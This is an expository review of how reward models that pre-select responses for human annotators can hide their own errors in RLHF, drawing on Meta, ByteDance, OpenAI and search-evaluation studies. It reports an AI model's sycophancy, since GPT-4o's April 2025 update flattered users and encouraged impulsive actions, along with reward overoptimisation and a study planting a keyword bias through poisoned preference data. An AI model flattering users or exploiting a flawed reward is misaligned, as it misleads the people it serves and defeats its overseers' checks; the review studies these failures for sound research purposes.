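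Hahm and colleagues planted this bias deliberately, and they say it remains an open question whether ordinary training produces anything similar. A small amount of biased data may be enough, though. In another test, they added pairs in which only the preferred response contained the keyword to ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, the resulting reward model favoured the keyword about as strongly as before when used to pick the best of several responses.

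### When retraining makes an error worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated rounds can reinforce errors because ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's responses become training data for the next reward model. They propose adding a term to each response's score that estimates how the response would change the next reward model. The term lowers the scores of responses that the current model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates.

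In a simulation with a known best answer, the standard loop first approached that answer and then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often reduced it substantially. The reward model learned from only the 50 most recent samples, with five new ones added each round, so each sample was dropped after ten rounds. A team that keeps all its labels would not lose old samples this way.

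The exact correction requires knowing how wrong the reward model is, so the researchers also devised a version that doesn't. In its simplest form, this version is the change in a response's score from the previous reward model to the current one. If the score rose from 1.0 to 1.4, the previous model had probably underrated the response, and the correction is positive. If the score stayed at 0.5 because no label affected it, the correction is zero, so this version can't distinguish a blind spot from an accurate score.

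The team then ran 500 rounds with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. The policy wrote eight candidates for each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. Another language model supplied the preference labels. On 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the version based on score changes won 54.6% of comparisons with the standard loop, excluding ties. A version that used the labelling model to measure the reward model's errors won 63.2%. The difference suggests that past changes in a reward model's scores are a weak substitute for new judgements. Both comparisons test how the policy picks a candidate to train on, not whether hiding candidates from the labeller does harm.

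Other experiments found less damage. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), repeated DPO training against a single reward model left results on general benchmarks, including school mathematics, largely stable, although reusing the same data in every round gave worse policies than updating it. A mathematics benchmark, however, is unlikely to detect a growing preference for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the scores implied by a DPO policy correlated only weakly with length on the training data but substantially on the policy's own responses. A team that checked for the bias only in its original labels could easily have missed it.

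### Models that label their own data

Some methods use the reward model instead of people to label the new data. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) had a policy write 64 responses to each prompt. A model trained on human preferences picked the best and worst, and they added this pair to the training data with the best labelled as preferred. They then trained a new reward model on equal amounts of human and machine labels.

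This raised accuracy on held-out human preferences by up to about 2.3%, compared with the roughly 1% that Pace and colleagues cite for doubling the training data. They also prove that if the first model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, a label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε when the number of responses is very large. With an error of at most 0.1, at least 80% of labels would be correct. The guarantee disappears when the error reaches 0.5. If the model gives a concise answer a 5% chance of winning and people would choose it 70% of the time, the error is 0.65, so the guarantee does not apply.

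In the earlier example, where the reward model ranked concise answers last for all 1,000 prompts, having people compare its top- and bottom-ranked answers would raise the concise answers' share of wins from 30% to 59%. If the reward model supplied those labels instead, it would record 1,000 more losses for concise answers. Their share of wins would fall to 9%, and the weight on concision would fall from −0.85 to about −2.37. Pace and colleagues also suggest keeping only the labels with the highest confidence, but that wouldn't remove the model's confident mistakes.

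Self-rewarding training, which also dates from 2024, goes further by letting the policy judge its own responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which a response's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy. Suppose the policy gives one long answer a probability of 20% and one concise answer 5%. The long answer then gets the higher reward, even if the concise one is better. With a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the current policy, the ratio of their probabilities would grow from 4 to 16 after one round and to 256 after two. This method works well if the policy's most probable answer is usually the best, but nothing corrects the policy when it isn't.

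Adding people to such a loop may not be enough if a model filters the responses first. *The Alignment Game* studies generative models that retrain on their own outputs after the model's owner filters them and users choose among those that remain. The long-run result depends on how closely the owner's preferences match the users'. Selection happens in the same order as in pre-ranking, but the surviving outputs train the generative model itself, so the theory doesn't directly predict what happens to a reward model's errors. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* notes earlier work in which human selection steered a single model of this kind towards what people wanted, and extends the analysis to several models that learn from one another.

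### The same loop with and without a filter

None of these studies compared otherwise identical loops with and without a reward model filtering the candidates. Figures from Hahm and colleagues suggest how much a filter could change the responses people see. In a version of their experiment without the "can you" trigger, 45.4% of the policy's responses contained the keyword, compared with 97.2% when their reward model picked the best of 16. If annotators compared two responses chosen independently in this way, only about 5% of pairs would contain exactly one response with the keyword, compared with about 50% for pairs of unfiltered responses.

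Wolf and colleagues' setup could test this with only a few changes. The policy would write eight responses to each of 1,000 instructions instead of two. In the first round, the gold model would label one random pair per instruction, since there would be no reward model yet to filter them. From the second round on, the gold model would continue to label random pairs in one loop, and in the other it would label the two responses that the latest reward model scored highest. Both loops would use the same number of labels, keep the labels from every round and restart from the original policy each time.

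After each round, the gold model would score all 8,000 candidates, including the 6,000 that received no label. The researcher could pair unlabelled responses with labelled ones and count how often the reward model and the gold model disagreed about which was better. The two policies would gradually write different responses, so the researcher should also test both reward models on a fixed set of responses from the original policy. If some of the starting labels unfairly penalised concise answers, the researcher could follow a known error from round to round.

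If the filter creates blind spots, both loops should correct overrated responses, but only the one with random pairs should reliably correct the penalty on concise answers. If the penalty faded equally fast in both, the reward model would be learning enough to correct it from similar responses that people do see. A third loop could use random pairs for 5% of instructions and the top two responses for the rest, to measure how much a little exploration helps.

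The filter might not be the only cause of such a result, because the policy might stop writing concise answers even without one. The researcher could isolate the filter's effect by repeating the comparison with every candidate coming from the original policy.

This experiment would need fairly little compute. Wolf and colleagues report that four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Two loops with eight seeds each would take about 850 processor-hours, plus some time to generate and score the extra candidates.

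## What published pipelines report

Developers publish little about how they choose the responses that annotators compare. No developer discussed below describes showing people only the highest-scoring responses, the simplest form of pre-ranking. Some use reward models or other automatic scorers to choose conversations for annotation, suggest a ranking or flag labels for another look. The two most relevant descriptions, from Meta and ByteDance, don't give any response's propensity (its probability of being selected for review), so outsiders can't work out what these steps withhold.

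The clearest case of using scores to select response pairs for human review comes from a benchmark rather than a training pipeline. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on legal questions. Annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric, and either fixed rules or a proprietary language model scores the candidate responses. In each pair, the preferred response must rank in the top half and outscore the other by at least 10%. An annotator then checks the pair, and the team keeps it only if the annotator agrees with the automatic preference.

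A good response that the scorer puts in the bottom half can never appear as a winner. When an annotator catches a mistake, the team drops the pair instead of reversing the label. Suppose the scorer is right about 80 of 100 pairs and annotators catch all 20 mistakes. The benchmark then keeps only the 80 correct pairs, and a reward model with exactly the same faults as the scorer would get 100%.

### Where reward scores enter Meta's pipeline

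*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of how Meta trained the language models behind its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The main goal was engagement, which Meta measured by how often the average user was active (breadth) and how much the active users did (depth). It compared versions in week-long A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one version or the other.

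Meta has far too much traffic to annotate, so software selects conversations for annotators. It removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix by language, character, conversation length and other features, including prompt difficulty, which the team measures with reward scores. Reward scores can therefore affect which conversations people review, although Nie and colleagues don't say how much weight they give to difficulty.

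Reward scores also determine some of the policy's training data without human review. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one joins the training data if it reaches a fixed threshold. For reinforcement learning, the team favours prompts whose responses have low or widely varying scores.

Meta uses a different process to produce the pairs that annotators compare. It samples alternative responses from a pool of policies, or has a model rewrite a response following experts' instructions. It then filters the pairs by features such as the difference in length or number of emojis. Nie and colleagues mention no filter on reward scores at this stage. By their description, a response that the reward model underrates can still reach annotators, so the reward model does not choose between responses for review in this pipeline.

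The filter on length should stop the reward model from learning that longer responses are better just because annotators tend to pick them. But if paired responses differ by 10 words instead of 50, each label provides only 1/25 as much information about length. Annotators would then have little opportunity to correct a reward model that already favours long responses for some other reason.

### Low scores that did not mean difficult prompts

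Meta found that reward scores measured difficulty poorly. When the team chose the prompts with the lowest average scores, role-play and romantic conversations were over-represented fourfold. Nie and colleagues attribute this to longer conversations tending to receive lower scores, whether or not they were harder to answer.

Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Suppose three responses to a factual question score 1, 2 and 3, and three responses in a long role-play score −4, −3 and −2. A rule that selects prompts with low average scores would choose the role-play, although the reward model separates the responses by the same margins in both cases.

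The team now looks for prompts whose responses vary widely in score. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or subtracting one, doesn't change their variance, so the two prompts above would rank equally. But if the reward model can't distinguish a specific answer from a vague one, it will give them similar scores and the prompt will look easy, even though people's judgements of it would be especially useful.

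A threshold in rejection sampling has the same weakness as a low average. With a threshold of 0, the training data would include the best response to the factual question but nothing from the role-play. Nie and colleagues don't report how many prompts of each type pass their threshold. The fourfold excess is good evidence that reward scores can distort the mix of topics in a real pipeline, but it is weaker evidence about blind spots, because low-scoring conversations got more attention under this selection rule.

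### Accuracy on each new batch

Nie and colleagues also tested each reward model on the batch of human preferences that followed its training data, then retrained it with that batch included. For static data, annotators judged the last response in a stored conversation. For interactive data, they chatted with a character and judged its responses as they went. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model and the annotator preferred the same response.

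| Batch (2024) | Static, before retraining | Static, after | Interactive, before retraining | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2 | 72.1 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| November | 55.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| December | 61.9 | 74.2 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

Before retraining, the reward models did little better than chance on new interactive data. If Meta had used them to choose which of those responses people saw, the choice would have been almost unrelated to what annotators liked.

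Distribution shift could explain the low figures even without a filter. Meta released a new version of the policy between each pair of consecutive batches, so the reward models were scoring text from a policy they had not been trained on. Version 10, released between the September and October batches, also added images to conversations unprompted much more often. In a separate A/B test, Meta trained the same starting model on either prompts from recent traffic or prompts from earlier versions' traffic. Recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, which suggests that the data goes out of date quickly.

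Disagreement among annotators lowers all of these figures. In another experiment, three people judged each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. When the test used one randomly chosen verdict per pair, accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% with or without training. But disagreement alone doesn't explain why accuracy in the table rises by roughly 12 to 17 points after retraining, because it limits scores both before and after.

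The jump is a reason not to call these errors blind spots, because annotators saw the responses that revealed them and retraining corrected many of them. A blind spot would involve responses missing from every batch, and accuracy measured on the batches doesn't cover those responses.

### Failures that users saw

In November 2024, Meta released version 12, which had an unusually high win rate over its predecessor. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response higher. Nie and colleagues calculated it separately for conversations with users and for internal ones.

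| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12's loss of depth is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%. Nie and colleagues attribute the loss to overoptimisation and recommend keeping the win rate below 65%. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14, like version 11 before it, exceeded the limit and still increased engagement substantially. Version 12 stands out more clearly for its low win rate on internal conversations. A large gap between the two win rates may be a better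 warning than a high value of either, although one failed release is too little evidence to establish that.

If the reward model overrated version 12's responses, releasing them exposed the error, so this was not a blind spot.

The preference-based reward model may not be the only cause. Meta had also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would give a response a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason for no longer using these models directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that they contributed to the failure. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it. The missing thumbs-up counted as a negative example in training, so the models learned to favour long answers over clarifying questions. A team would make a similar mistake if it recorded every hidden response as a loser.

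Nie and colleagues report that version 12 also used too many emojis, and their work suggests a cause outside the reward model. They removed all emojis from responses before scoring, so the reward model could not reward emoji use. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation. A persistent fault in a policy therefore does not prove that its reward model has a persistent error.

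An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

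OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI calls the problem a blind spot in its evaluations, which is a broader use of the term because people did see the sycophantic responses. Users often rated these responses well, so more ratings of the same kind would probably have strengthened the preference for sycophancy. The expert testers' doubts were useful because they didn't depend on the signals that had already supported the update.

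### A preference for English replies to Hindi prompts

In the case from *CharacterFlywheel* that most resembles a blind spot, Meta's models often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, or added an unrequested English translation. The team noticed the problem in live traffic and found that the reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. They collected extra preference pairs to correct the bias and also trained the policy on examples based on the failures.

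On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and the share with unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Improvements elsewhere in the paper are smaller. The policy matched the user's language for 62.1% of Hindi prompts in version 13 and 85.6% in version 15. Over the same versions, the rate for Spanish rose from 58.2% to 98.0%, so part of the Hindi improvement may have come from changes not specific to Hindi.

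The team found the bias because users received the English replies, even though good Hindi replies may have been rare. To correct the reward model, the team then needed people to compare English and Hindi responses.

The account doesn't show that a filter had kept Hindi replies from annotators. Having too few Hindi examples in the preference data would produce the same bias, and so would a preference for English inherited from the Llama model on which the reward model was built. The team also changed the training data for both the policy and the reward model at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the new preference pairs alone.

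Not every bias will be this easy to spot in live traffic. A user who writes in Hindi can tell at once that a reply is in English. But if the reward model penalised expressions of doubt, users would get confident answers and might never realise that a more careful one had been available.

### Rankings that annotators start from

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance used reward models to guide annotators when training a model that works with text, images and video. The company's best internal models write several responses to each prompt. Software then filters the responses for variety, using measures such as similarity of wording and meaning and balance of length. The latest reward models give the responses an initial ranking, which guides annotators as they compare them on a five-point scale.

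The filters do not use reward scores, so this process doesn't hide responses from annotators for scoring low, as a top-two rule does. Annotators can see a good response that the reward model ranked last and move it up. The risk is that they anchor on the model's ranking, which would make their labels partly repeat it.

In the earlier example, annotators would prefer a concise answer to a long one 70% of the time. If the reward model ranks the long answer higher and annotators accept that order without comparing the answers in 20% of cases, the concise answer will win 56% of the time, and the labels will still push the reward model in the right direction, though more weakly. If they do so in more than about 29% of cases, the concise answer will lose more often than it wins, and the labels will support the penalty.

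ByteDance says it uses the suggestions for efficiency and to make evaluations more consistent and objective. Annotators who follow the same suggestion will agree with each other whether or not it is right, so their consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. The description of the process includes no comparison of annotators with and without suggestions. Other parts of the task may reduce the risk. Annotators have to mark and explain problems such as invented facts, which requires a closer reading. They also choose the response that needs the least editing and improve it, which can add an answer that none of the models wrote.

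In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see reference notes and the policy's analysis of what the user wants, but no suggested ranking. They score each response separately before comparing them. This avoids anchoring annotators on an order, but if the analysis is wrong about what the user wants, it may lead them to accept responses with the same error.

An experiment on choice blindness gives some idea of how carefully annotators would check a ranking someone else had filled in. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's own choice has been replaced with another. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each person 20 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset. After some of their choices, participants had to explain why they preferred the response they had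 picked. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as their choice.

The 50 participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 participants noticed none.

| What the explanation contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
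| Details from the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could apply to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people clearly defended the response they had rejected. More often, they described the one they had chosen, without objecting to the swap. Language models sorted the explanations into these groups, and Wu had the results checked by hand. The published 95% confidence interval for unnoticed swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, assumes that the 200 trials were independent. Each person contributed four trials, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

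The experiment suggests that people often fail to object to a wrong record of their own judgement, so permission to change a ranking is not much of a safeguard by itself. However, the page showed only one response, so participants couldn't compare it with the other. Many of their preferences may also have been weak, as they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The results don't measure anchoring, because the swap came after people had made up their minds, whereas a suggested ranking appears before. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, who saw suggestions before they labelled anything, are a closer match for ByteDance's annotators.

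Wu also reversed labels in the same dataset to test how errors affect reward models. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. If annotators rely on a suggested ranking mainly when two responses are hard to separate, anchoring could do more harm than its frequency suggests.

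ByteDance could test whether the reward model's ranking anchors annotators by showing the same responses to three groups, one with the ranking, one with the ranking reversed and one with no ranking. Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% in how often annotators choose a certain type of answer would take about 350 comparisons per group, or more if each annotator made many of them.

### When agreement with a model replaces a check

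In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues use human labels to find their reward model's mistakes before they let the model approve any data. They started with preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, people carefully labelled a small set, with help from search engines and other tools, and the team tested the reward model on it. For each of these pairs, the team then retrieved similar ones from the unchecked data for language models to label. The number retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the response people preferred:

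$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The number of similar pairs the team retrieves depends on p, the probability the reward model gives to the response the human preferred. The team retrieves one pair if p is 0.95, four if p is 0.6, and eight if p is 0.05, where the reward model is confidently wrong. A rule that selected only uncertain pairs would skip that last case, because 0.05 is as far from an even split as 0.95. The team needs the human labels to tell a confident mistake from a confident correct answer.

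The method finds only mistakes that occur in the human-labelled set. The search matches pairs by their prompts and by descriptions of what a good answer needs, not directly by the difference between the two responses. If the reward model misjudges a concise answer to a cooking question, the search might therefore retrieve more cooking questions in which both answers are long. Language models label the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, so any bias these models share with the reward model could survive.

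The second stage covers tens of millions of pairs and involves no people. If the best reward model from the first stage is confident in a pair's existing label, the team keeps the pair without asking language models to check it. This saves a lot of computation but treats right and wrong labels unequally when the reward model is biased. For example, if it strongly favours long answers, a label that wrongly prefers the long answer passes without a check, while a label that correctly prefers the concise one is more likely to be checked. If the language models make mistakes, they will make more of them on the labels that could have corrected the bias.

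Liu and colleagues also guide this selection with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. It should catch some errors that the first model misses, but it depends on the same human-labelled data and can't be expected to detect a type of error missing from that data. The resulting reward models did very well on seven benchmarks, but those results don't show whether a particular bias survived the filtering.

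### Random samples alongside the model's choices

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an older OpenAI classifier that detects harmful text, such as threats and sexual content. The classifier isn't a reward model, but the team also used it to choose most of the texts that people labelled. They didn't rely on its scores alone.

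The team scored a large random sample of real traffic with the latest classifier. It then selected texts for labelling in three ways: some at random, some because they scored high for harmful content, and some because they scored near 50%, where the classifier was least certain. Labelling the high-scoring texts reveals false alarms. Harmful texts with very low scores can reach annotators only through the random selection, which corresponds to exploration in pre-ranking.

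Harmful content was so rare that random selection alone would have required many labels to find enough examples. In a test with three rounds, the team scored 500,000 texts per round and labelled about 2,000. About 40% of the texts selected by the three methods together were harmful, compared with 3.4% under random selection. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the combined selection, or about 13 in 2,000 labels, compared with 0.03%, or fewer than one, under random selection. The classifier improved more in every category when it was trained on the combined selection. For the rarest categories, that result may depend on very few cases, since a random sample of 5,500 texts, the size of the team's validation set, would contain only about two hateful threats.

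The same arithmetic limits what random selection can find. The classifier had trouble with misspellings and deliberately disguised words, so it probably gave some harmful texts very low scores. If one text in 10,000 were harmful but scored very low, a team that labelled 2,000 random texts per round would find one every five rounds on average. Markov and colleagues don't report what share of the labelled texts they chose at random, and they changed the mix over time.

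The team was less careful to include low-scoring texts when auditing the labels. For each category, auditors rechecked ten texts that annotators had labelled as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group was meant to include harmful texts that annotators had missed, but it left out any that the classifier had scored low. The team had tried auditing random texts and found it uninformative, because nearly all of them were harmless, so annotators seemed accurate even if they mislabelled the harmful ones.

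Before each release, testers at OpenAI also wrote their own examples to look for failures. They found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#" and to harmless sentences such as "I hate black cats!". The team responded with 69,000 artificial examples. Some applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object, to teach the classifier that neither a negative word nor the name of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the classifier's score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, while its score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093.

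## What other fields found when they checked the cases a model had passed over

In three other fields, a model also decides which cases get a label, and researchers have later checked some that it passed over. People who evaluate search engines judge only the documents that some engine ranked highly. Lenders learn about repayment only from applicants they approve, and recommendation services record reactions only to the items they show. The evidence from search is by far the most detailed. In some collections, adding the missing judgements made almost no difference, and in one it changed which engine came first.

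### Judging only what search engines rank highly

Researchers compare search engines using a test collection, made up of a fixed set of documents, a list of topics and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. Nobody can read half a million documents for every topic, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of workshops that began in 1992, uses a method called pooling. Each team submits one or more runs, which are its engine's ranked lists of documents. Judges read every document near the top of the selected runs, for example in the top 100 of each. All other documents count as irrelevant.

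If no search engine ranks a relevant document highly, it is wrongly recorded as irrelevant, and a later engine that finds it gets no credit. Pre-ranking has a milder effect, because a response hidden from reviewers usually gets no label rather than a wrong one.

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded that TREC had probably missed many relevant documents but that its comparisons between engines were reliable. Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections*, cite his estimate that pooling could miss up to half of the relevant documents. According to a slide from NIST, the US standards institute that organises TREC, the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across engines, though very unevenly across topics. The even spread across engines helps explain how the comparisons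 could be reliable despite the missing documents.

Suppose one engine finds 60 relevant documents and another finds 40. If the judges missed half of each, the count is 30 to 20 and the better engine still scores higher. If they missed 35 of the first engine's documents and only 5 of the other's, the count is 25 to 35 and the worse engine scores higher, although fewer documents are missed overall. The ranking therefore depends less on how many good items are missed than on whether those items have something in common. A blind spot affects one type of response, so Zobel's reassuring result does not extend to it.

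### When the pool filled up with one kind of document

In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) found a collection whose missing documents did have something in common. TREC built it in 2005 from 50 topics and AQUAINT, a set of about a million news articles. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents per topic. The runs used many different methods, so the organisers expected the judgements to be reliable.

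Unusually, Sabir Research built the queries for one run from the words that occurred most often in documents that judges had already labelled relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents that this run added to the pool, about 405 were relevant and came from no other run. Without them, its score would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.202, on a scale where 1 means every relevant document ranks above every irrelevant one. The run's score was only slightly above the median, so a method can be mediocre at ranking and still be very good at finding relevant documents that other methods miss.

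The documents that only Sabir found used fewer words from the topic's title. On average, a title word appeared in 53% of them, compared with 72% of all the documents the judges had marked relevant. In the older collection, which was half the size, a title word appeared on average in 59% of the relevant documents for the same topics. Buckley and colleagues' explanation is that search engines sensibly rank documents with title words first, and a larger collection contains more such documents. If the pool stays the same size, these documents eventually fill it and push out relevant ones that use different words.

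A labelling team could cause the same crowding by generating more candidates per prompt without labelling more of them. Suppose the policy writes a list a quarter of the time and the reward model always ranks lists first. With four candidates per prompt, the top two are both lists for about 26% of prompts. With 16 candidates, this rises to about 94%, and people can no longer correct the reward model's preference for lists on those prompts.

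Search researchers often check for pooling bias with a leave-out test based on Zobel's work. They remove the relevant documents that only one team found, then rescore that team's runs to see how much the scores change. The table gives the average change for four collections.

| Collection | Documents | Documents judged from each run, per topic | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 news | 528,155 | 100 | 0.8% |
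| AQUAINT news | 1,033,461 | 55 | 3.2% |
| Web pages, 2004 | 25 million | 85 | 9.6% |
| Web pages, 2005 | 25 million | 100 | 3.9% |

Buckley and colleagues warn against trusting the acceptable-looking figure for the 2005 web collection. Most of its runs searched for title words, so they would all miss the same documents, and removing one team's finds would change little. The researchers consider the collection suitable for comparing engines that emphasise title words but not for testing other kinds. A team that selects candidates with several reward models could run a similar test by dropping the labels that only one model's choices produced and retraining. A small change would be reassuring only if the reward models had learned from different data.

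A skewed shown set does not always mean that relevant documents were missed. In a smaller collection of 250,000 web pages, title words appeared in 85% of the relevant documents on average, well above AQUAINT's 72%. Buckley and colleagues searched the collection with Sabir's method and had a judge read the top 15 unjudged pages for each of 50 topics. They found less than one new relevant page per topic. Relevant web pages may use title words more often than relevant news articles do.

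### A collection that held up after two decades

The most thorough check of a hidden set found very little bias. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) re-examined the 1999 TREC-8 collection in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* Many researchers suspected that the collection would underrate neural search engines because they can match a question to a document that uses different words.

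The team took five new runs, three of them from neural models, and 52 old runs whose documents had never entered the pool. Judges read every unjudged document in each run's top 50. Of these 3,842 documents, 158 were relevant, or about 4%, and 18 of the 50 topics had no new relevant documents. The team ranked all 134 runs with the old judgements and again with the new ones added. By the main measure, only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. The best neural model moved from 52nd place to 51st.

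TREC-8 had advantages that few labelling projects share. Its pool drew on 71 runs, including several in which people refined the searches, and judges read more than 1,700 documents per topic. A team that shows annotators two of eight responses, chosen by a single reward model, relies on one selection method and reviews far fewer items.

The neural models were also only average at this task, partly because their developers had trained them on other data, so a stronger engine might have found more. The judges read only documents that some run had placed in its top 50, so the check could not reveal relevant documents that all 57 runs ranked lower. A random sample could reveal such documents, and TREC tried this in 2006. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) describes how judges labelled both a pool and a random sample that reached deeper into the rankings.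 In a related paper, Soboroff (2007) reports that the search engines ranked "somewhat differently" on the sample than on the pool.

Other test collections have proved less reliable. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) warns that pools built from the results of traditional search engines tend to underestimate neural ones. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, by Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, examined ClueWeb, a large web collection where judges sometimes read only the top 20 results from each run. It found the pools too shallow for measures that depend on knowing all the relevant documents. The success of TREC-8 is therefore better evidence for deep, varied pools than for pooling in general.

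### When people preferred the unlabelled passage

Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, studied MS MARCO, a dataset with far fewer judgements per question. It contains real questions from Bing users and 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, people saw ten passages that Bing had retrieved, and they marked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. A public leaderboard then ranked search engines by how high they placed the marked passage.

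The researchers tested a neural engine ranked 30th on the leaderboard with 6,980 questions. For 5,112 of them, its first choice was not the marked passage. Crowdworkers compared the two without knowing which was which and preferred the engine's choice 58.6% of the time. An engine that always put the marked passage first would therefore get a perfect score, even though people would like its answers less than the 30th-place engine's.

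For 500 questions, the researchers then collected the first choices of several leading engines and had crowdworkers compare them with each other and with the marked passage. This took 4,210 comparisons and cost just over $1,000. They used the winning passages as new labels and scored 16 engines again. Of the 120 pairs of engines, 21 changed order. The top engine fell to seventh, and the third-place engine moved to first. In this case the missing labels did change decisions, since researchers use the leaderboard to judge which methods are worth pursuing.

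This experiment is closer to pre-ranking than the TREC studies, because people compared two good answers instead of judging one document at a time. Most unjudged documents in a news archive are unrelated to the topic, which helps explain why only 4% of those newly judged for TREC-8 were relevant. The hidden answers to the rice question, by contrast, would mostly be reasonable attempts, and some could easily be better than the ones annotators see.

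However, the 58.6% does not directly measure what selection hid. The people who marked the original passages had to find an answer, not the best answer, and the ten passages they saw may have included some that crowdworkers preferred. Even when the marked passage was the engine's first choice, crowdworkers preferred the engine's second choice about a third of the time.

The effect varies with the material, even when the method is the same. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) ran a leave-out test on four datasets by removing everything that only one family of search models had found. This reversed the order of ten pairs of models on a COVID-19 collection, eight on a financial collection, one on another financial collection and none on a set of general questions. The families' results overlapped more on the general questions. Judging the new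 documents whenever a model joined the comparison removed all 19 reversals.

That remedy depends on having enough budget. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the 2021 organisers ran out of judging resources while many relevant documents were still unlabelled. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), NIST now discourages use of the 2021 collection. The organisers prefer to judge the pool and then have a classifier propose more documents until new relevant ones become hard to find. If the classifier shares the pool's bias, though, it could struggle to find relevant documents even when many remain.

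Relevance changes little over time, so a search researcher's label on a missed document can remain useful for decades. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* cites earlier work in which new judges relabelled old pools and the ranking of the search engines stayed stable. Labels on a policy's responses go out of date faster, as the engagement gains from recent prompts at Meta suggested. But a labelling team can generate the responses it lacks, while search researchers can't write the documents missing from a collection. If the team suspects that its reward model penalizes concise answers, it can ask a language model for a concise answer to every prompt and have people compare it with a long one the same week.

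### Lending to people the model would reject

Lenders have tried to correct for selection without approving more applicants. In reject inference, they estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add these estimates to the training data. One common version trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to predict the outcomes of some rejected ones, and retrains on both groups.

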